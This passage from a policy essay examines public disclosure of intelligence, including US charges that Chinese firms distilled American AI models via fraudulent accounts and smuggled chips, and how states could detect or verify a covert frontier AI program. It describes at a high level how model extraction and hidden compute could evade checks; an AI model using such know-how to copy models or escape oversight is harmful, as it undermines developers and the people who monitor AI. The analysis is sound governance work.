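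The department released little evidence about the wider balloon fleet, but other governments could check their own records. Japan re-examined unidentified objects seen over its territory between 2019 and 2021 and said it strongly suspected that three were Chinese surveillance balloons. The United States was asking very little of other governments, mainly that they share its alarm and watch their own skies. By the end of June, the Pentagon assessed that the balloon had not collected intelligence while crossing the United States.

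American officials' favourite example is Serbia in September 2023. According to Calabresi, more than two dozen armed Serbs had killed a Kosovar police officer on 24 September, and Serbian forces were gathering along the border with Kosovo. Britain, Italy and other countries with troops in Kosovo had failed to ease tensions through diplomacy, and the press was paying little attention. After John Kirby described the build-up to reporters on 29 September, European governments joined the United States in pressing Belgrade, and Britain announced it would send more soldiers to Kosovo. The Serbian troops were pulling back within days.

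This is about as good a result as a disclosure can have, and it took less than two weeks. But NATO already had a force in Kosovo, so Serbia risked fighting the alliance if it crossed the border, whereas Russia faced no such risk in Ukraine. American officials also only feared that Serbia might be preparing to invade. Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić, denied it, and if he was telling the truth, the troops would have gone home without the disclosure.

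The same officials told Calabresi that months of releases had not stopped North Korea from arming Russia, and that attempts to make Iran stop supplying the Houthis in Yemen had also failed. Jon Finer claimed that disclosure had deterred Russian arms deals with China and Iran. This gives disclosure too much credit in Iran's case, since Russia was attacking Ukraine with Iranian drones by the autumn of 2022. Some releases required almost no action from anyone. Before Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Kirby listed ways in which China might retaliate, including firing missiles into the Taiwan Strait. A White House official said the aim was to make the retaliation less shocking.

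The United States also accused China of nuclear testing, which a neutral organization already monitored. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly tested nuclear explosives, including on 22 June 2020, and had muffled the blasts to hide them. China denied it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which runs a worldwide network of seismic stations, said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on 22 June 2020.

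American officials then pointed to a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded by a station in Kazakhstan. The organization agreed that the station had picked up two very small events, 12 seconds apart, but said they were far too weak for it to determine their cause. Its network can reliably recognize explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

The Americans gave a date and a place that others could check, which they had not done for the Russian film plot, but the results were inconclusive. Sceptics could also point out that the claim was useful to Trump's officials, because he had called a few months earlier for American nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

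### What Washington has said about Chinese AI

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have published intelligence that another state is hiding a frontier AI project. American officials have, however, accused Chinese developers of copying American models, obtaining banned chips and helping China's armed forces.

US officials gave the least evidence for their charge that Chinese technology companies were helping China's military. In June 2025 an unnamed State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was helping China's military and intelligence services. That November the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that contained declassified top-secret intelligence about Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. According to the memo, Alibaba was giving the Chinese military technical support for operations against targets in the United States. The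 newspaper could not verify the claim, which Alibaba called nonsense. Of these charges, the one against Alibaba came closest to the method of 2022, including the use of a newspaper to publicize it, but the officials did not ask other governments to do anything specific.

### Copying by distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a larger and more capable one. Developers everywhere use the technique. The dispute is about Chinese companies doing it with American models whose terms of use forbid it.

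David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said on 28 January 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. The detailed figures came later, from the companies. OpenAI warned American lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to replicate its models. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had made more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These firms hold the account records, so they are well placed to know, but they also compete with cheap Chinese models and have an interest in restrictions on them. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, writes that a company can stop a direct attack fairly easily, but that a developer can also buy other people's conversations with a model,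 which is much harder to catch.

On 24 April the State Department sent a cable to its posts around the world, telling diplomats to raise the alleged copying of American models with their foreign counterparts, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). The cable's stated purpose was to warn of the risks of using distilled models and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up". In it, the department said the copies matched the originals only on selected tests and had been stripped of their security protections. The department also sent a protest to Beijing.

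The cable contained a complaint about American intellectual property and a warning about product quality, but no clear request, so a foreign ministry might reasonably have wondered how to respond. Many Western and some Asian governments had already banned their officials from using DeepSeek, citing data privacy, and none seems to have announced a new restriction because of the cable. DeepSeek's models remained among the most popular on international platforms for open models. The Chinese embassy called the charges groundless. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described the cable as an extension of an American domestic agenda into diplomacy.

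The next accusation was about a single model, Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in mid-July and which did well at coding and reasoning. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, alleged on X that Moonshot had used large-scale distillation on Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, noted that Kratsios gave no evidence that Fable's outputs had been used to build K3. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation a "heist".

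AI researchers objected on two grounds, as Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Some said the officials had not justified the claim. Others said that copyright does not cover a model's outputs, so copying them would not be theft. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July.

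Xian's argument about the dates is weak. Anthropic had announced Fable 5 on 9 June, which would make the gap about five weeks. A developer can also train most of a model over many months and use a rival's outputs only in the last stage. The dates therefore don't show whether Moonshot used Fable 5's outputs.

### The September advisory

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that six developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, together extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They describe a grey market of proxies, known as transfer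 stations, that hide where requests come from, and premium subscriptions that whole teams of developers share. They also state without qualification that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3.

The advisory was much more detailed than anything the government had published before. But for DeepSeek and Moonshot, it only lists the models they copied and the skills they took. The agencies do not include the account records or traffic that would let a reader connect those lists to the two companies, or explain how much of the evidence they collected themselves. If most of it came from Anthropic and OpenAI, the advisory is those companies' accusation with the government's endorsement, and a foreign government should not count it as a second source.

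One claim in the advisory conflicts with release dates that anyone can check. The agencies write that DeepSeek used a dozen American models to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of that September. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. It published updated versions of both models later that year, and the agencies may have meant those. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence.

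The copying quite likely did happen, given what the companies can see in their own records. But careless dates make it harder to trust the agencies on points that outsiders can't check, such as what the Chinese government knew.

The agencies chose their main audience well, because American AI companies can test the warning against their own logs before they spend anything on it. The agencies asked these companies to look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share what they learn. They also called for a coordinated response that would include allied nations, but didn't ask the allies for anything definite.

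Beijing answered the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Commerce Ministry also called the charges groundless, but added that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times, 2026). The Commerce Ministry's answer is probably the more effective one abroad, because it lets a government dismiss the accusation without deciding whether it is true.

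American officials didn't help their case by disagreeing about how serious the copying was. The agencies wrote that it threatened America's technological leadership. On the day they published, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Dallas that because the Chinese distill American models, "they can never get ahead of us".

### Smuggled chips

Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as Stan (2026) reports in *White House*. The United States bars the sale of these chips to Chinese firms. Kratsios published no evidence for these claims either, but chips are physical goods whose sale leaves records that others can check. By the end of the year, investigators and reporters had found out a good deal about a related case.

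One disclosure concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) sets out the warning signs, drawing on reporting by the New York Times. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia partner in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a newly created Singaporean entity and about three weeks after Washington tightened its rules on sales to Chinese-owned firms. It had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, with Alibaba as its main customer. An outsider can find much of this kind of information in company records.

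Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, had earlier denied that anyone was diverting the company's chips to China. After an 11-hour closed interview in Congress on 1 December 2026, Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang had agreed under oath that some chips had gone there. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) covers the interview. Two days later, Huang told senators that he had probably learned around 2025 that some chips were possibly being smuggled. McGuire notes that Huang would not or could not say how many chips Megaspeed received. Huang's admission also does not confirm that Moonshot trained anything in Thailand.

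The US government may never have formally warned Nvidia about Megaspeed. Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month, though Megaspeed reportedly went on receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Nvidia says it never received the formal letter that the department uses to tell an exporter that it needs a licence for a particular customer. Meeks and Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, both want to know what officials told Nvidia. If Nvidia is right, the government spent 2026 warning other countries about Chinese AI companies without having formally warned the American company that could have cut off the supply of chips.

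When Washington did act, it imposed controls that did not depend on persuading the Thai government. On 16 November it issued a rule requiring licences for exports of AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and stopped Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power that they were not allowed to buy. By 26 November Nvidia had told server makers, including Dell and Supermicro, to suspend deliveries to Thailand and other countries in the region, according to Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (2026). Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) called the affair a pretext for controls that Washington had wanted all along.

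### Which features went with success

The table compares the main cases. The judgments about drawbacks and success are rough, and another reader might rate some of them one step higher or lower.

| Case | Could others check the main claim? | Cost of the request | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Partly, and Moscow did not offer inspections | Moderate | American states backed the blockade |
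| Iraq, 2003 | Yes, and inspectors found little to support it | Very high | Security Council did not authorize war; some allies joined |
| Huawei, from 2018 | The law and the code, but not Beijing's intentions | High | Slow and partial, helped by sanctions |
| Balloon, 2023 | Yes, by looking up | Very low | Some governments reviewed old sightings |
| Serbia, 2023 | Partly | Low to moderate | Quick pressure from Europe; Serbia pulled back |
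| Chinese nuclear tests, 2026 | Partly, with no clear answer | Unclear | No visible change |
| Distillation, 2026 | Mostly only by the American companies | Unclear | No visible change by allies |
| Smuggled chips, 2026 | Partly, through company records | Washington imposed it | Nvidia froze deliveries |

The disclosures that succeeded fastest, in Cuba and Serbia, concerned weapons at known places. In both cases, the disclosing government had forces nearby and asked for something that others could do within days. Israel's naming of Hezbollah's missile sites in Beirut looks similar, at least with respect to the evacuation of those sites. When the claim was about intentions or future harm, as with Huawei, allies acted late, and sanctions influenced Britain more visibly than intelligence did. The distillation campaign has produced the fewest visible results abroad, perhaps because Washington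 has not told other governments what it wants them to do.

These eight cases cannot establish causes. Several are included because they are famous, and Serbia is included because the people who ran the disclosure program chose to talk about it. The features of the cases also tend to occur together. Visible weapons tend to call for quick and limited responses, while hidden technological risks tend to call for expensive ones, so we can't tell from these cases whether governments were hard to persuade about Huawei because of the evidence or because of the cost of responding. Mahathir's answer suggests that cost was the reason for some governments.

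## Whether disclosed intelligence could rally states against a covert AI program

If a government were secretly building frontier AI, foreign intelligence agencies could probably find a large data center, but they would struggle to prove what it was for. Russia's build-up posed a similar problem in 2021, when French and American officials agreed about the troops but not about Putin's intentions. Since 2025, several research groups have estimated what intelligence agencies could find out about a covert AI program. Most ask whether governments could police a future treaty, so they say much more about detection than about persuading other states.

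### What intelligence could find

Researchers often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, named after an AI chip that Nvidia began selling in 2022. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts of electricity and gives off nearly all of it as heat, so its cooling equipment is often the best clue in overhead images. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can reliably pick out sites above that size. They acknowledge that this rests on a single analysis, in which an image-recognition program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

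Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reach similar estimates in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. The table combines both sets of estimates.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Electricity | If the owner does not hide it | If the owner hides it |
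|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Easy to find | Hard to hide, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Usually possible to find | Might escape notice |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Uncertain | Would probably escape satellites |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Very difficult | Very difficult |

Intelligence agencies may do better than this, since they have satellites and sources that academic researchers lack.

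Chips may be easier to track than buildings. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore advises governments to track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for and so set a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI had located only 15 percent of the 20.2 million in specific buildings.

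Smuggling makes the chip count less certain. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The high figure could supply a serious secret program, but 10,000 chips would barely fill one visible data center.

Some forecasters find this less worrying. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. According to an estimate quoted in the discussion of *Plan A*, a Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. Rodriguez and Cox write in a summary of the plan that about 99 percent of AI computing power sits in large data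 centers that states could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. Even so, one percent of the chips Epoch AI counted would be about 200,000. The AI Futures Project also says its members had different intuitions about covert projects.

Electricity use can narrow the search for a covert AI data center but seldom confirms that a site is one. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s use about as much power as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out. A 10-megawatt site is more conspicuous, but Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 ordinary data centers are at least that big. A foreign agency would also have to obtain the utility's records.

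The people working on a covert AI program may reveal more than its buildings do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by the research organization RAND, count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. Anyone on a covert project of that size might talk, or say something revealing on the phone. Their movements could also be informative, as could a halt in their publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

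*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether anyone is doing forbidden AI research, and puts whistleblowers first among those aimed at covert projects. Scher suggests asylum for whistleblowers' families and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. This source of intelligence may shrink, though, because AI systems are taking over more of the research, so a secret project will need fewer people.

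### What would remain in doubt

A data center's purpose is much harder to establish than its existence. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and the military. The building looks the same in each case. Scher and Thiergart doubt that measurements such as power use could reliably reveal what chips are doing if a government were trying to mislead observers. Baker and colleagues think such measurements can help distinguish training a model from using it, but are too coarse to show what kind of model it is.

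Research on algorithms may leave no trace. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. Testing whether an idea works at full scale takes many more chips, so a program that moved from experiments to a frontier model would become easier to detect.

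Whether a training run had broken a rule would depend on where the rule set its limit. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare give a ceiling for the total number of calculations in a run, and the ceilings range from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold difference. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the lower figure. At the same speed per chip, larger clusters would take this long:

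| Ceiling | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 calculations | 12 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 10^27 calculations | 32 years | 3 years | 4 months |

Under the low ceiling, a site too small for satellites to identify could break the rule in less than two weeks. Almost any large data center could break it in an afternoon, so a photograph of one would prove very little. Under the high ceiling, only huge sites could break the rule, and those are hard to hide. But developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, the high ceiling would soon allow models it was meant to prevent.

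### How the AI case differs from Ukraine

A data center used for a covert AI program would be visible, as Russia's troop buildup was, but it would have a more ordinary explanation. An army can claim to be on exercise for a few months before it has to withdraw or fight, while a data center can operate for years among many others that do nothing secret. The Washington Times (2025) reported on a study by Strider, a private intelligence company, and the think tank SCSP that gave the addresses, computing capacity and operators of 207 AI data centers in China. A state that accused China of using another data center for a covert program would have to explain how it differed from those.

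The warning would also lack a date. Those who doubted the American forecast in December 2021 found out in less than three months whether it was right. A secret AI project might run for years and end with a model that its owner never released. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power would make a period of very rapid, AI-driven progress about six times slower. If so, other states would have more time to respond to a small hidden project, but they would also wait longer to learn whether the warning was true.

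#### The missing rule

Russia was about to break the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, but a government that secretly trained a powerful model would probably break no international rule, because no agreement limits the size of the models a state may train or requires it to declare its data centers. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that sell the most capable models in Europe, but it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though their agreement restricts almost nothing else.

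The newest text is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States and China did not sign. The text, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), affirms a "common responsibility" for safe AI and says that no state or company can manage the risks alone.

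The signatories of the Paris Call promised ways to shut systems down, outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call was too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). An accuser could cite the call to show that several governments consider advanced AI a shared danger, but not to show that a hidden training run in China or the United States was a violation.

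In 2026, the American think tank IFP recommended that Washington and Beijing use their official dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines on rapid advances in AI and prepare ways to check compliance, though this would still fall well short of a rule.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and require states to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. To check on one another, states could use "national technical means", the arms-control term for their own satellites, intercepts and other remote sensors. As Washington and Moscow did in their 1972 treaty on missile defences, members would promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring. They would also promise not to deliberately hide anything from that monitoring.

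If states had promised not to hide anything, hiding a data center would itself be a breach, so an accuser would not have to prove what the computers were doing. A satellite picture and a list of declared sites might be enough to show the breach.

Other drafts also rely on national intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten found that six of the eight proposals include satellite surveillance, but only two list cyber or signals intelligence. The count of two may be slightly low, since "national technical means" usually also covers intercepts. Still, the drafters seem more comfortable with satellites than with intercepts, although intercepts are more likely to reveal a program's purpose. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

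#### What allies would have to give up

A coalition against a covert AI program could be smaller than the 30-member NATO alliance that Washington was trying to rally in the winter of 2021. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korean and American firms make the memory. If the Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and American governments cut off a program that depended on imported chips, it would struggle to grow, even if no other country joined them.

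But each government in this small group would risk a great deal. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, over fears about how its owner was running it. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and within weeks European carmakers were running short of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended the order that had given it control in November. A government that remembered this would want strong evidence before it blocked sales of chipmaking machines to China.

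Allies would risk less if the accuser asked less of them. They could check their own export records or question a company about a suspicious order without provoking Beijing much. They would not have to believe the warning to do this, just as they did not have to believe Russia would invade to plan sanctions in 2021.

### Whether allies would trust an American warning

Allied governments have become more wary of the United States since 2025, though most of the public evidence is about their willingness to share intelligence with it, and there is less about whether they believe what it tells them. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week during a dispute over peace talks. That October the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they had become more careful about what they shared with American agencies,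 partly because they feared that politicians would misuse it. In November CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it thought American strikes on them were illegal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the report false.

Denmark's military intelligence service went further in its public assessment that December, writing that the United States was using its economic power to impose its will and no longer ruled out military force, even against allies. The next month Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland, then dropped the threat within days.

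Allies also have reason to wonder whether the intelligence America shares with them would be free of political distortion. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, dismissed the two officials in charge of the National Intelligence Council. Its analysts had contradicted Trump's claim that Venezuela's government directed a criminal gang. In August the Pentagon removed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose analysts had judged that American bombing set back Iran's nuclear program by only a few months. The administration either gave other reasons for these removals or gave none, but a foreign official could easily conclude that analysts who disagreed with the White House were risking their jobs.

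Allies may still accept an American satellite picture, because they depend on American intelligence and the warnings about Ukraine are the best recent evidence of how good it can be. The loss of trust probably affects statements of judgment, such as "we assess that this site is training a military model", and a secret Chinese AI program would mostly raise questions of this kind. To accept such a statement, an ally has to trust both the analysts and the politicians who choose what to publish, and the 2025 dismissals make the politicians look less reliable.

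Other states would also have reason to doubt an American warning about a Chinese program. American companies compete with Chinese ones, and in 2026 American officials had already made several accusations against Chinese AI developers with little public evidence. A warning from a government with less at stake might be more credible. The United States could also be the accused, in which case European governments would have to decide whether to believe Chinese intelligence about their main ally.

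### The case for publishing

Nobody who has written about covert AI programs makes a full case for publishing intelligence about them, so the strongest case has to come from arguments about other subjects.

Zegart argues that disclosure helped Washington rally its allies over Ukraine. That argument might apply more strongly to a covert AI program, because the key allies control supplies the program needs. They could slow a program that was still buying chips by halting deliveries, whereas sanctions could not take away the army Russia already had.

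Baker and colleagues suggest that a country without much intelligence of its own could trust the United States to watch China, and China to watch the United States, since each would badly want to know if the other was cheating. Weaker states might therefore listen when one accuses the other. But Baker and colleagues were writing about a treaty, where a false accusation might end an agreement that the accuser wanted. The argument is weaker without a treaty because the accuser has less to lose.

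Publication might also prompt insiders to reveal more evidence. Scher and colleagues expect that some people inside a forbidden project would be frightened of it. An engineer who had been told the work was routine might learn the truth from a foreign news report. There is some sign that AI workers will act on such fears. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP. But openly asking for a policy is much safer than revealing a state secret in an authoritarian country.

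Secrecy would also become less valuable the longer the accuser waited. If a model was nearly complete and the accuser thought it extremely dangerous, there would be little reason to protect a source for later use. This is an inference from the general theory of disclosure, and it holds only if publication could still affect the outcome.

### The case against

The strongest objection to disclosure follows from Carnegie and Carson's argument for keeping quiet about a violation that others might copy. They studied nuclear programs, but the problem looks severe in an AI race, because a country that learned of a rival's secret program could speed up its own without breaking any rule.

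Few countries have enough chips to copy a frontier AI program quickly, so the country most likely to copy one is the accuser. In the late 1950s Americans heard warnings of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union from politicians and leaked estimates, and both parties supported building more missiles. By September 1961 better intelligence showed that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 intercontinental missile launchers, far fewer than earlier forecasts. A warning about a secret Chinese AI program could likewise lead Washington to expand its own AI efforts, even if officials had published the warning to win support for restraint.

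Daley gives a different reason for caution. He thinks people exploit doubts about cheating for political ends. In early 1963 Moscow offered three inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven, because earthquakes and underground explosions could look alike. The talks failed, and that year's treaty left out underground tests. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise use an unproven accusation as evidence that no agreement could be policed.

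Publication could also put sources at greater risk than it did over Ukraine. Scher and colleagues quote an AI executive who would trust fewer than 150 people in the world with a huge budget to build a frontier model. If only a group of that size knew a project's real purpose, publishing one accurate sentence about it would leave investigators with a short list of suspects.

More dangerously, a state might attack a cloud company's data center after mistaking it for part of a covert AI program. Baker and colleagues include cyberattacks and military strikes among the ways states might enforce an AI agreement, although they hope the threat alone would be enough. A government that had publicly called the data center a grave danger would face pressure to act.

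These objections are strongest if the accuser cannot say what it wants others to do, and Carnegie and Carson's argument for silence then looks stronger too. If the accuser can name a shipment to stop and the allies able to stop it, publication could slow the program directly, which may be worth the risk of a race.

### A hidden data center: what should an ally do?

Suppose a government announces that a rival has put 50,000 advanced chips in an unmarked building and is using them to train a secret military model. It releases commercial satellite pictures of the cooling equipment, shipping records for some of the chips, and a one-sentence summary of an intercepted conversation. The rival says the building is a commercial data center whose owner kept quiet about it to protect customers. The accuser asks an ally to stop servicing the rival's chipmaking machines.

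The numbers in this example are invented. Before the announcement, the ally would have put the chance that such a site was a secret military project at 20 percent. The pictures don't change that estimate, because a commercial site would need the same cooling. The site's concealment raises it to 33 percent, because the ally thinks military projects are twice as likely as commercial ones to be hidden. The estimate doesn't go higher because a company using smuggled chips would also want to hide them. The ally also thinks the accuser would be twice as likely to publish such an intercept if the charge were true as if it were false, which raises the estimate to 50 percent.

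If the ally proposes an inspection, it should interpret the accused state's reply based on whether that state has a duty to let inspectors in.

| | No duty to admit inspectors | Treaty duty to admit inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects that would refuse | 90% | 90% |
| Commercial sites that would refuse | 60% | 10% |
| Ally's estimate after a refusal | 60% | 90% |
| Ally's estimate after inspectors are let in | 20% | 10% |

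If no treaty requires a state to admit foreign inspectors, an ally can infer little from its refusal, because many honest governments would also refuse. Refusing inspections that a treaty requires is close to admitting guilt, so the ally can learn something from the agreement even if inspectors never enter the building.

The ally's response should also depend on the burden of each step. If checking its own export records imposes a burden of 1 unit and prevents 10 units of harm when the charge is true, the ally should check them at any estimate above 10 percent. If cutting off service for the machines imposes a burden of 7 units and prevents the same harm, the ally should wait until it is more than 70 percent sure. So at 50 or 60 percent it should search its records, question its exporters and prepare the legal orders, but keep servicing the machines. Only a refusal under a treaty would justify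 cutting off service.

The ally might have time to ask questions. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 50,000 chips would need about eight months to reach 10^27 calculations. A few weeks of questions would do little harm if the warning came in the first month, but if it came in the seventh, the model might be finished before the ally decided. Daley writes that finding a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model is too late to serve as a warning.

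An inspection could also be inconclusive. The inspectors might find 50,000 chips serving commercial customers that day but be unable to tell what the chips had done the month before. The accused's claim that the site is commercial might be partly true, if it rented out most of the building and trained its model in the rest. The inspectors would need reliable records of past use, which a site has little reason to keep unless a rule requires them.

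### Making a warning easier to believe

#### Evidence that others can reproduce

An accuser could begin by publishing facts that other governments can check themselves, such as the site's coordinates, dated pictures from more than one commercial satellite company, the owners' names, and details of any chip shipments that left records in other countries. The list of 207 Chinese data centers shows how much private investigators can find without spies. A government that could not use its secret evidence might point such investigators to the right building and let them publish what they found.

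The accuser could also make testable predictions, such as that the site would double its power supply by June. These would partly make up for the lack of an expected date like the one in the Ukraine warnings. A few correct predictions would show that the accuser had good information about the site, but they would not prove that it housed a covert program, because a commercial data center might expand on the same schedule.

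Recordings and documents may become less persuasive. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will flood the world with disinformation and noise, and argues that human sources will matter more as a result. That would make disclosure harder, because human sources are the evidence a government can least safely publish. The disinformation would also make physical evidence more valuable, since a government that doubts a picture of a building can buy another picture to check it.

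#### Confidential sharing

States can give secret evidence to the International Atomic Energy Agency for checking, but AI has no equivalent agency. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would create one, with an office that receives intelligence from states and tips from whistleblowers and keeps both confidential.

The draft has a serious flaw for this purpose. The technical body would have to pass everything it received to both the United States and China. If Washington submitted a report from an agent in a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would be entitled to see it. The rule is meant to reassure two governments that don't trust each other, but it would discourage both from sharing their best intelligence. A better rule might give the accused government the conclusion and a chance to answer, while a few cleared experts kept the evidence.

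For technical disputes, Daley similarly suggests a panel that both sides trust, which would protect its methods but publish its conclusions and their uncertainty. IFP wants countries with national AI institutes to build up their ability to jointly verify AI agreements. Until a treaty exists, experts from several of these institutes could perhaps review an accusation in private. The group would be more convincing if some members came from countries with no stake in the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. Its approval would mean something only if it could also find the evidence too weak, and an accuser would have to accept that risk.

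#### Requests for inspection

Demanding an inspection requires less of allies than demanding sanctions, and an inspection gives an innocent government a way to clear itself. Baker and colleagues recommend starting by asking for clarification when the evidence is ambiguous. If that fails, investigators could look more closely at the suspicious site, then ask for more intrusive access. In extreme cases, they could demand that the operator switch the chips off during the investigation, or impose partial penalties.

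Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an accused state would have to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the executive council then ordered a challenge inspection, inspectors could enter the site within 24 hours. But the council would have to agree by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China, the two countries most likely to run a large covert program. Either could block an inspection of its own territory, so the procedure would work better against other countries.

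Even a stronger right can go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection that the inspected country cannot refuse, yet Scher notes that no member has ever done so. Governments have preferred to ask questions. In October 2021, 45 countries used the convention to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within days, mostly by asking questions in return.

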